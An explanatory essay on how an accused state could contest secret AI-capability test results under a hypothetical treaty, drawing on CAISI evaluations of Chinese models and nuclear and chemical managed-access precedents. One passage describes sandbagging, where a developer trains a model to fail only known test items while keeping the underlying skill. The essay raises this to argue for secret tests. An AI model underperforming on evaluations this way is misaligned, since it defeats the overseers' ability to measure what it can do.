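# How a State Accused of Breaking an AI Agreement Could Contest Secret Test Results: Cleared Experts, Neutral Panels and Observed Re-runs

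## How an AI compliance verdict is reached and challenged

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to check whether its members comply. If it limits what a model can do, the obvious way is to test the model by setting it tasks, scoring its answers and comparing the score with the limit. The result is a verdict, a finding that the model does or does not breach the agreement. The testing state is the state that runs the tests and issues the verdict, or an inspectorate that does so for several states. The accused state is the state whose model fails. No AI treaty with such a procedure exists, but researchers have drafted treaties, borrowing from older ones on chemical and nuclear weapons.

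In a hypothetical case, states A and B have agreed not to release any model that can break into industrial control systems without human help. They have set the limit at success on 20 per cent of a set of test tasks. A tests one of B's models on 200 secret tasks, counts 62 successes, or 31 per cent, and announces that B has exceeded the limit. B asks to see the tasks and A refuses. B now faces sanctions over a test whose tasks it has never seen, and its own engineers, who know the model best, cannot tell whether the finding is right.

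### The parts of a verdict

A's verdict has five parts, and an error in any one of them could overturn it.

| Part | In the constructed example | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and safeguards that A tested | B's developer; A and everyone else too, if the weights are public |
| Test items | The 200 tasks | A |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, computing budget and settings A used to draw out what the model can do | A |
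| Grading | The rules for what counts as a success, and the people or programs that applied them | A |
| Threshold | The line at 20 per cent | Both, since it stands in the agreement |

B has the model and a copy of the treaty, and A has nearly everything else. Even the threshold depends partly on A, because A chose the tasks, and a limit of twenty per cent means something different for easy tasks than for hard ones. A is equally free to choose how to elicit the model's abilities. A model that fails a task at the first attempt may solve it when given fifty attempts and a debugger, and an agreement may well not specify which result counts. If A reached the model through an online service, it has only the provider's word for which version it tested.

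Limits on computation are easier to argue about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. The draft says that limiting capability would be preferable, but that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Limits on computation are also easier for both sides to check. The draft estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. If the two sides agree on the number of chips and the hours they ran, B can check A's figure with simple arithmetic.

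Nothing comparable exists for capability, and the draft still provides for evaluations of models in the monitored band, partly so that the thresholds can be adjusted. Governments also test foreign models without any agreement, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In such cases, they have no obligation to defend the result to the other side.

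### Why the testing state keeps the test secret

A held-out test keeps its questions secret so that models cannot train on them. Normally, a developer who obtained the questions might teach the model the answers to raise its score without improving its ability. In a compliance dispute, however, B wants a low score. If B's developer had the 200 tasks, it could train the model to fail or refuse only those tasks and leave the underlying skill intact. This is a form of sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, whether by its own choice or its developer's. In its next round of testing, A would then clear a model as dangerous as the one it had found in violation.

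Some test items also contain dangerous information. A question about making a virus spread more easily needs an answer key good enough to grade answers, and such a key is close to a set of instructions. In the constructed example, a task may rely on an unpatched flaw in real control software.

A may also need to protect its intelligence about B. If A obtained an unreleased model through an informant, the version number alone could expose that person, and the choice of tasks could show B which of its programmes A has been watching. If another country's intelligence service supplied the information, A may not be free to disclose it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes what intelligence services call the third party rule, under which a service that receives shared information may not pass it on without the originator's permission,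 possibly not even to an oversight body. The same paper, from MIRI, proposes an inspectorate that would rely heavily on information from national agencies, and that inspectorate could therefore hold proof it has no right to disclose.

These are all legitimate reasons for secrecy, though secrecy could equally hide a botched test. Each reason also justifies excluding different people. The risk of training on the test items is a reason to withhold them from B's developers, but only until A retires the items. The hazard argument applies to the general public and has little force against an official from B who already works on the same hazards. Intelligence sources must be hidden above all from B's government, perhaps for decades. So even if A cites all of these reasons, it has not shown that it must withhold all the evidence from everyone in B. That leaves room for partial disclosure, which means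 showing only some of the evidence, or showing it only to some people.

A state accused of breaking an AI agreement could contest secret test results in three ways. It could send a cleared expert, one of its own nationals, to read the secret evidence under enforceable limits on what the expert may pass on. A neutral panel of experts from several states could see all the evidence and report a conclusion. Or the state that ran the disputed test could hold an observed re-run, repeating the test with representatives of the accused state or of other states present.

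Whatever form the procedure takes, A will want a test it can still use afterwards. B will want to find any mistake, and it will distrust a procedure that could only confirm the verdict. Third parties, the states outside the dispute, must decide whether to believe the verdict and act on it. Most lack the laboratories to judge an AI test themselves, so much will depend on who vouches for it.

### The request for clarification

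Before any of that, a dispute would probably begin with a letter, on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*. A member that doubts another's compliance may ask it for an explanation. The other member must reply within 10 days, giving enough information to answer the doubt and explaining how that information answers it. The doubting state can also go through the Executive Council, the convention's governing committee of member states, which must forward the request within 24 hours. The same 10-day deadline then applies. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Council may have a group of experts examine "all available information and data" and write a factual report. The Council can also hold a special session, and if the doubt persists 60 days after the request, all the members can hold one. At any point, the doubting state may demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice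 visit to any site it names.

MIRI copied this procedure and shortened it. Under *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's text on the website for its book *If Anyone Builds It*, the accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify it within 5 days. After that, the concern can go to an Executive Council, which may order more documentation, hold closed technical sessions and recommend how to resolve the matter. The accompanying commentary attributes the halved deadline to the speed of digital developments and adds that even 5 days may be too long.

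The drafters hope that rulings will come fast enough for states to wait for them before acting, because the draft permits any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project to take protective action, up to cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. A state that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but the draft does not require it to publish its evidence. This omission matters, though it may not be deliberate, since the drafters say that they are not policymakers and offer the whole text as an illustration.

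The clarification stage does little to help a state accused on the basis of a secret test, because both texts require the suspected state to do the explaining. That makes sense for a chemical plant, whose owner knows what it produces and has the records. In the dispute between A and B, however, A has the facts that need explaining. B can use its 5 days to send its own test results and training records, but it cannot explain why A's test came out at 31 per cent. If B replies that its own engineers measured 12 per cent, A will end the exchange by answering that B's engineers did not try hard enough.

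A few clauses of the Chemical Weapons Convention do offer an accused state some help. A state that demands a challenge inspection must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. A state under suspicion may ask the Council to clear the matter up, and the Council must share relevant information it holds with a member that asks for its help. But the word "appropriate" qualifies each of these duties, and the Council can only share what members have given it. The group of experts is the most promising of these instruments, but it is part of the procedure that the doubting state starts. An accused state that asks for help is entitled only to the assistance the Council considers appropriate.

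The 2025 version of MIRI's draft goes further for the United States and China. Its technical body would have to give both countries everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, so either one would see the body's file if accused. The same article gives other members no such right, and it does not cover evidence that a rival's agencies never gave to the body. The rule that both sides must approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection does not help much either, since it covers who may enter a site but not who may read a test.

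Clarification can still catch simple errors. If A names the model version it tested, B may be able to show within days, without either side revealing a secret, that it never released that version or that someone had removed its safeguards.

### Where the politics stand

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to accuse each other of breaking an AI agreement, have only just resumed talks on AI. Their officials held a first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, that channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start again, and in September, after Xi's state visit to the United States, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation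 On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The dialogue's stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither quoted passage provides for one side to test the other's models, or for a forum to dispute the results.

The agenda moved a little closer to testing in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for Washington on the dialogue, said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods is useful because a verdict means little to a state that does not recognise the kind of test behind it, but sharing them gives neither side a right to check the other's findings. Trump and Xi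 met in Shenzhen the following week. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

The incident channel could at least carry an accusation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that named contact points and an agreed classification of incidents would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. The same article describes an earlier failure of such lines in 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI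 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A US accusation against Chinese AI companies in September 2026 gives an idea of how an accusation goes without a procedure. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accuses six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs. No agreement between the United States and China forbids it, so the accusation was not a compliance verdict. The entry on the developer DeepSeek lists twelve American models, the skills copied from them and when the copying took place, but it does not include the account records or traffic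 logs that would let a reader check any of this.

The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, but also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American firms use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, added that the advisory "provided no evidence". Beijing was thus disputing both whether the claims were true and whether distillation was wrong. An agreement with a defined limit would narrow the disagreement over what is allowed, but the two sides could still disagree about what had happened.

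The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the American company Anthropic released only at the end of September 2025. The date may simply be loosely worded. China had no body before which it could raise the discrepancy, and the United States had no duty to explain it.

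## What an accused state needs to check, and how little it may need to see

B wants a low score, so it can use only the mistakes by A that raised the score. If A gave the model poor tools, or included tasks that no model could solve, the true score is above 31 per cent, and B would do better not to mention it.

Six kinds of error could inflate a score. B could expose four of them without seeing a single secret task.

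| Possible error | How it could inflate the score | Least disclosure that would expose it | Secret tasks B must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model or faulty installation | A tested a copy that someone had trained further or stripped of its safeguards | A fingerprint of the tested file, and that copy's score on a public test | None |
| Broken test items | The answer sits in the task's own files or on the web | Pass and fail records for many models, then a sample of the passed items | A few |
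| Unfair or unrepresentative settings | A allowed more attempts, tools or computing than the agreement does | The prompt with the task cut out, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts | None |
| Grading errors | The grading program accepts wrong answers | The grading rules, and the model's working on a sample of passes | A few |
| Chance | A lucky run carried the model over the limit | The number of tasks and the result of every run | None |
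| Selective reporting | A ran several tests and announced only the most damaging | A list of tests dated before the first run, and a log of all runs | None |

The fingerprint is a short code that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so B can compare A's code with the one for its own release. If A used B's online service, it never had the file, so it would have to tell B when it sent its queries for B to look up which version was running. B would then probably learn which account A had used. B has little reason to look for a faulty installation, because that normally lowers a score. A can still rule one out easily by showing that its copy gets the usual result on a public test.

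In its own evaluations, CAISI has found models passing tasks they had not solved themselves. Cybench is a set of 40 public hacking tasks in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 found solutions on the web three times, and the company's o3 model did so once. CAISI discovered this by analysing the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step, and could not have told these four passes from ordinary ones by the scores alone.

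The answers to a held-out test should not be on the web, but its authors can still leave a solution in the wrong folder or write a grading program that accepts nonsense. Outsiders help find such faults in a public test. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the public test Terminal-Bench, thanks community members for reporting issues in the public code. Only a secret test's own staff can look for its faults, and that is the best argument for letting B see at least a few tasks.

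Settings are much easier to disclose. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a public test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, includes its full prompt, with blanks for the languages and commands. It also states that the model has network access for downloading packages, and that the grading tests stay outside the model's workspace until the evaluation. A could publish as much about its own test without revealing a task, and B could learn from the network setting whether its model had been able to look anything up.

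Selective reporting is harder to detect, because B cannot ask about a test it does not know exists. Governments do hold results back. In Just Security, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leadership was indecisive. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Gizmodo, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while it implemented a new executive order. Neither episode shows that anyone picked results to make China look worse, but a government that decides case by case what to publish could do so without B being able to tell.

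A can guard against the suspicion with a cryptographic commitment, a published code that fixes a file's content in advance without revealing it. A lists the tests it will run, publishes the code for that list, and shows B the list only if there is a dispute. If A has changed even one word since then, the code will not match. The commitment does not prove that A ran no other tests, so B would also want the computing logs.

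### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The closest thing to a real case is CAISI's (2026) capability assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried out in April and published on 1 May. It was not a treaty finding, and the tester's scores were lower than the developer's. But DeepSeek was in much the same position as B, because some of the evidence against its own account came from questions it could not see.

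CAISI concluded that V4 was about 8 months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. It read DeepSeek's own data as implying a gap of about 2 months, because they showed V4 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months", so the two sides were closer than CAISI's summary suggests.

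The scores show where they differed.

| Test | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32%, estimated from part of the test | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
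| FrontierScience | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 is ahead of Opus 4.6 on four of the last six tests and never more than five points behind on the other two. On the first three tests it trails by 14 to 17 points. One explanation is that DeepSeek's training data contained public test questions, which would inflate its scores on public tests. Another is that the mathematics tests have become too easy to separate models that all score above 90 per cent. A third is that something about the first three tests put V4 at a disadvantage. DeepSeek could not determine the cause from the published figures.

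To turn nine scores into one, CAISI used an approach based on Item Response Theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. If the difficulty is three units higher, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Nobody can observe capability or difficulty directly, so a program finds the values that best fit the record of which models passed which tasks, here for 35 models and 16 sets of tasks. CAISI then converted the capability values to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time,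 Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about three times in four, and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

CAISI took several precautions that an accused state would also want. It chose its tests before it had the results. It ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and gave all the models comparable computing budgets and the same agent software, which lets a model use tools. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation.

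DeepSeek could verify much of this, because it has the model and could repeat the seven public tests with the budgets and software that CAISI named. It could not see the tasks in PortBench, which CAISI wrote, or those in the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation. It did not know which of the 285 hacking tasks CAISI had run. It also had to trust CAISI's statement that it had chosen the tests in advance, because CAISI did not say when or where it had recorded the list.

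CAISI could safely have given DeepSeek much of the information it lacked. The hacking tasks are public, so naming the ones CAISI ran would reveal nothing secret. The pass and fail records would be even more useful, and CAISI could share them for the secret tasks too. The scoring formula uses only which models passed which tasks, so CAISI could number the secret tasks, withhold their text and give DeepSeek the whole table of results. DeepSeek could then recompute every model's capability. It could also look for odd results, such as weak models passing a task that strong ones fail, which often means the task is faulty. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, encourages this kind of analysis in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which estimates item difficulty from the results of 22 models on three benchmarks.

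Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, running simulations under 18,000 conditions. They found that the estimation techniques that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable rankings and item difficulties when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread. Without the records, DeepSeek could not tell whether CAISI's 35 models were enough. An agreement could avoid the problem by setting its limit as a percentage of tasks passed, which anyone can recount.

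### What critics and other estimates add

Brand and Lambert (2026) raised the most specific objections, in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a survey of newly released open models. They traced the large gap to the same three tests. CAISI had extrapolated the hacking score from a subset, PortBench was private, and ARC-AGI-2 was scored differently than on the public leaderboards. CAISI's weighting supports this explanation, because it counted five subject areas equally, and the tests within each area equally. If V4 took only the nine tests in the table, those three carried half the weight in its overall score.

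They also objected to the plain agent software, because developers train their models to work with richer tools such as Claude Code. Their example was Bun, a software project that had moved from one programming language to another, changing a million lines of code, although benchmarks with simple setups suggest that current models can't do such a job. This objection may well be right, but B could not use it, because better tools would raise its model's score and strengthen the case against it. The two writers also disagree about the size of the gap. Lambert also finds the benchmarks imperfect, but thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

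The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI, the tester, probably has a political agenda. It pointed out that the gap between American and Chinese models had stayed fairly constant on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while CAISI showed it growing. The suspicion is reasonable, but it gives DeepSeek nothing to check. An accused state that can only question the tester's motives will mainly persuade people who already shared its doubts.

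Most other estimates of the lag are somewhat shorter than 8 months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It separately estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had been an average of 4 months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Brand and Lambert's figure of 3 to 7 months comes from the same index, so it is not independent confirmation. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, considered DeepSeek's figure of 3 to 6 months broadly consistent with a US lead of about 7 months.

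These figures make CAISI's result look high but not absurd. They cannot show whether 44 per cent was the right score on PortBench, because only CAISI has the test. In May it announced plans to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but by early December it appeared not to have done so.

### The GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI's next major report on a Chinese model disclosed more, though it relied on the same secret test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), released in July, covers a model that Z.ai, a Beijing company, had published on 16 June. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the lag was roughly six months. That was two months shorter than in the V4 evaluation, but CAISI had since dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and added a new hacking test, so the difference does not show that China had gained on the United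 States.

This time CAISI reproduced two of the developer's public scores and published a margin of error for each test. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, give or take 4.5 points. CAISI also explained that it had run a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai and published the text, which tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without this prompt. In a compliance dispute, an ordinary instruction like this could determine whether a model falls above or below the limit, and A could show it without revealing any secrets.

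PortBench was still private. On scoring, the assessment added only that CAISI reports the highest percentage of hidden test cases that the model's rewritten program passed. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated test that CAISI had built. Z.ai could not examine that test.

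Later reports did not always disclose more. Six days later, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models that the agencies did not name. Without their names, Kimi's developer could not repeat the comparison, even on public tasks. A treaty with a fixed limit would at least remove the need for a comparison group.

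### Checking a sample of the passed items

Once A has handed over the fingerprint, settings, records and logs, the main remaining errors to check for are broken items and bad grading. To find them, B needs someone to read actual items, but a small sample may be enough. In a second constructed example, A's test has 200 secret items and the limit is 50 per cent. B's model passes 124 items, or 62 per cent, and A announces a breach.

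To bring the score down to the limit, B would have to show that 24 of the 124 passes were invalid, which would leave 100 valid ones. Suppose that exactly 24 are invalid, and that an expert acting for B reads 20 of the 124 passes, drawn at random. The chance that the first is valid is 100 in 124. If it is, 99 valid ones remain among 123, and so on. The chance that all 20 are valid is

(100/124) × (99/123) × … × (81/105) ≈ 0.009.

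So the expert would have about a 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one invalid pass, and would draw about four on average. The chance of drawing at least one would be 89 per cent with a draw of 10, and only 67 per cent with a draw of 5.

A clean sample is therefore strong evidence for A. If 24 or more passes had been invalid, the expert would almost certainly have found one. Finding a single invalid pass proves much less, because even if only 5 of the 124 passes were invalid, the expert would have a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the model would still be well over the limit at 59.5 per cent. The procedure therefore needs a rule for what happens after the expert finds an invalid pass, such as drawing a second, larger sample. Often A can also check the other tasks for the same fault without showing them to anyone. For example, if the expert finds a solution left in one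 task's folder, A can search the other folders for the same mistake.

B needs to show 24 invalid passes if A rescores each one as a failure. If the agreement instead requires A to strike invalid items from the test, the total shrinks along with the passes, and B needs 48 (76 passes out of 152 is exactly half). The draw of 20 would then almost certainly include an invalid pass, but B would have to prove twice as many of them. The two sides should settle this rule before any dispute, when neither knows which version will favour it.

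The calculation also assumes that the draw is random. If A picks the 20 items, it can pick the ones that best support its case. A should therefore first publish a cryptographic commitment to each item and transcript. The two states should then choose the item numbers together, for instance by each committing to a secret number and using the sum to start a public random-number program. The calculation further assumes that the expert recognises a fault on seeing it. To do so, the expert needs the task, the answer key and the transcript, and a good knowledge of the field. An expert who spots only half of the faults would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one.

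A has to expose 20 items, a tenth of the test. If B's developers might learn of them, A has to retire those items and write new ones, and the old ones still give B an idea of what the other 180 are like. Items that contain dangerous knowledge are a bigger problem. If a question describes an unpatched flaw in control software, B will still know about the flaw after A retires the question. A will want to keep such items out of the draw. But if A may withhold even 24 of the 124 passes, those 24 could include all the invalid ones, and B could no longer tell from a clean sample of the rest whether the verdict was sound.

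## Managed access in nuclear and chemical inspections

Arms inspectors face a similar problem whenever a state wants to keep part of a site secret. Their solution is managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let inspectors check whether the state is complying. The main rules come from two treaty texts, one nuclear and one chemical.

### Article 7 of the nuclear Additional Protocol

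After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a large secret nuclear weapons programme, part of it very near a research reactor that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already inspecting. The agency's agreements with member states largely limited inspectors to places where a state had declared nuclear material. In 1997 its governing board therefore approved the Model Additional Protocol, which opens many more places to inspectors, including factories that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

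In exchange, Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access to prevent the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The IAEA must then work out arrangements with the state, which might include covering equipment or switching off computers (Hirsch, 2004, *The IAEA Additional Protocol*). The state can name its sensitive places in advance or raise them later. The arrangements must still let the IAEA do what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

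The managed access article is most useful for how it divides decisions between the state and the agency. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) concludes from the negotiating record that the state decides which of its information is commercially sensitive, and the agency decides which inspection activities are necessary. Greece wanted the text to state the agency's half, but the chairman thought this unnecessary because everyone already understood it. Rivals negotiating over AI would be wise to include it in their text.

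States argued mostly about how many reasons for secrecy to allow. Germany feared that inspections would leak centrifuge technology, which it had kept classified since the late 1950s under an agreement with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. It proposed making managed access compulsory, and later proposed that any classified information should qualify. The Netherlands replied that a state could then classify whatever it wanted. Australia asked for a national security exception, but opposed the phrase a few months later because states could interpret it differently. The United States, which had experience of inspections with the former Soviet Union, warned against a text that would put everything under managed access. The article included neither "classified" nor "national security".

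An AI agreement could likewise list the reasons A, the testing state, may give for secrecy. It could leave out any general national security exception, which A could use to hide a badly run test.

Some states also worried about the inspectors' methods. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that Algeria, Egypt and Iran argued that states had to become familiar with new techniques before they could have confidence in the results. Under the compromise, the agency must show that a new technique works, obtain its board's agreement and consult the state, but at declared locations it does not need the state's consent. Argentina asked for the analysis behind the agency's conclusions, which is closer to what B, the accused state, would want. The final text obliges the agency to report its activities, its conclusions and the results of any enquiry into a question it has raised, but not to hand over the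 analysis.

Managed access has sometimes settled inspectors' questions. In 2014 Iran let the IAEA into its Gchine uranium mine under managed access, and the agency found the activities consistent with Iran's declarations. But Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, thought inspectors needed stronger powers once a state had broken its obligations and was not fully cooperating. In *IAEA Safeguards* (2008), he proposed temporary rights of access to people, documents and more locations, including military sites, where managed access would protect secrets unrelated to the investigation.

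### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules for its short-notice challenge inspections. Part X of its Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets deadlines for almost every step. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The two sides negotiate the site's boundary, and if they still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the location, the host's proposal stands. The host must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

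Before the inspectors go in, the host briefs them and may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors then write a plan, beginning where possible with the least intrusive methods. For each place, the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors may see and do. The host may take several kinds of protective measures:

- It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers.
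- It may limit chemical analysis to whether the chemicals listed in the convention, or their breakdown products, are present.
- It may ask the inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings instead of entering all of them, and do the same with rooms inside a sensitive building.
- In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must try to provide another way to clear up the concern. It may take measures to protect its national security, but may not use them to conceal a violation.

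The inspectors' report must assess how far the host cooperated and whether the access was enough for them to do their job, which gives the host a reason not to conceal too much. The host receives a draft within 20 days and may ask the inspectorate not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons.

These are good rules, but they may never have been applied to a real accusation. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that escorts chemical inspectors around American sites, wrote in an undated guide for industry that no challenge inspection had taken place anywhere in the world.

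### Parchin, 2015

The IAEA had a much harder case at Parchin, a military complex in Iran. Member states had given it intelligence that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000. The cylinder appeared to be a chamber for containing explosions of up to 70 kilograms, suitable for experiments on nuclear weapon designs. Iran denied ever having sought nuclear weapons. The agency first asked for access in February 2012. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) says that satellite images from the following years appeared to show Iran altering the building's outer walls, replacing part of its roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground around them.

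In July 2015 Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed on a confidential arrangement. The Associated Press transcribed a draft, and two officials told the AP that it did not differ from the final text. According to the Washington Examiner's *AP releases draft side deal between Iran and IAEA* (2015), Iran was to provide photographs, videos and seven environmental samples from inside one building, and samples from two points outside the complex. Environmental samples are usually wipes from surfaces, which can pick up tiny traces of past work. Iran would use its own authenticated equipment, built to the IAEA's specifications, and the IAEA's containers and seals.

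Critics called this self-inspection. Three Republican members of Congress, Mike Pompeo, Peter Roskam and Lee Zeldin, urged the US government to keep its nuclear sanctions in place. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, made the narrower objection that he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible nuclear weapons work had collected the environmental samples itself.

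The Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015) reported objections and the agency's reply. Tero Varjoranta, the agency's head of safeguards, said that it had let inspected countries take their own samples more than 40 times. He said that at Parchin it had agreed to the sampling points, monitored the process with video cameras, still cameras and GPS, and checked that the Iranians followed each step. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, also vouched for the samples, saying that "the Iranian side played a part in the sample-taking process by swiping samples" under the agency's responsibility and monitoring (Amano (2015), in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*). An Iranian spokesman said that no IAEA experts had been physically present. These statements are compatible if the inspectors watched by camera.

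Iran wanted to take the samples itself because an inspector's clothing can carry nuclear traces from an earlier inspection in another country, and at Parchin such a trace would have counted against Iran. B would recognise this concern. Rauf (2016), in *Environmental Sampling in Iran*, considered it reasonable and thought that Iranians could take the samples without spoiling the evidence. But he assumed that inspectors would be in direct line of sight, a stronger safeguard than the one Iran described.

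According to Rauf, technicians near Vienna repack such samples under numbers that hide their origin. The IAEA analyses one set and sends others to two or three laboratories, which it picks at random from a network of 18 in nine countries. Iran therefore could not choose who would analyse the wipes, even though it may have held them. The results must all match before the agency reports a finding.

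The IAEA concluded that the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's claim that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. It detected none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that would have indicated long-term storage of that kind. It did find two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. When Amano visited, the cylinder was not in the building. The IAEA also concluded that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

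The charge of self-inspection was therefore exaggerated, since the agency controlled much more than the critics implied. Heinonen's objection still stands, because the 40 earlier cases show only that the method can work, and he knew of none with as much at stake. The weakest point was the condition of the building, because three and a half years of building work might have removed evidence that the agency could not recover, however carefully it guarded the samples after the Iranians had taken them. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank that opposed the nuclear deal with Iran, argued that the arrangement had failed to resolve the issue and had made it harder for inspectors to return.

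Keeping the arrangement confidential also harmed the IAEA. Amano had to defend terms he could not fully disclose, while other governments read about them in a leaked draft. An AI agreement could avoid this by publishing the procedure for contesting a verdict, even if the evidence stays secret.

### The warhead exercises in Britain and Norway

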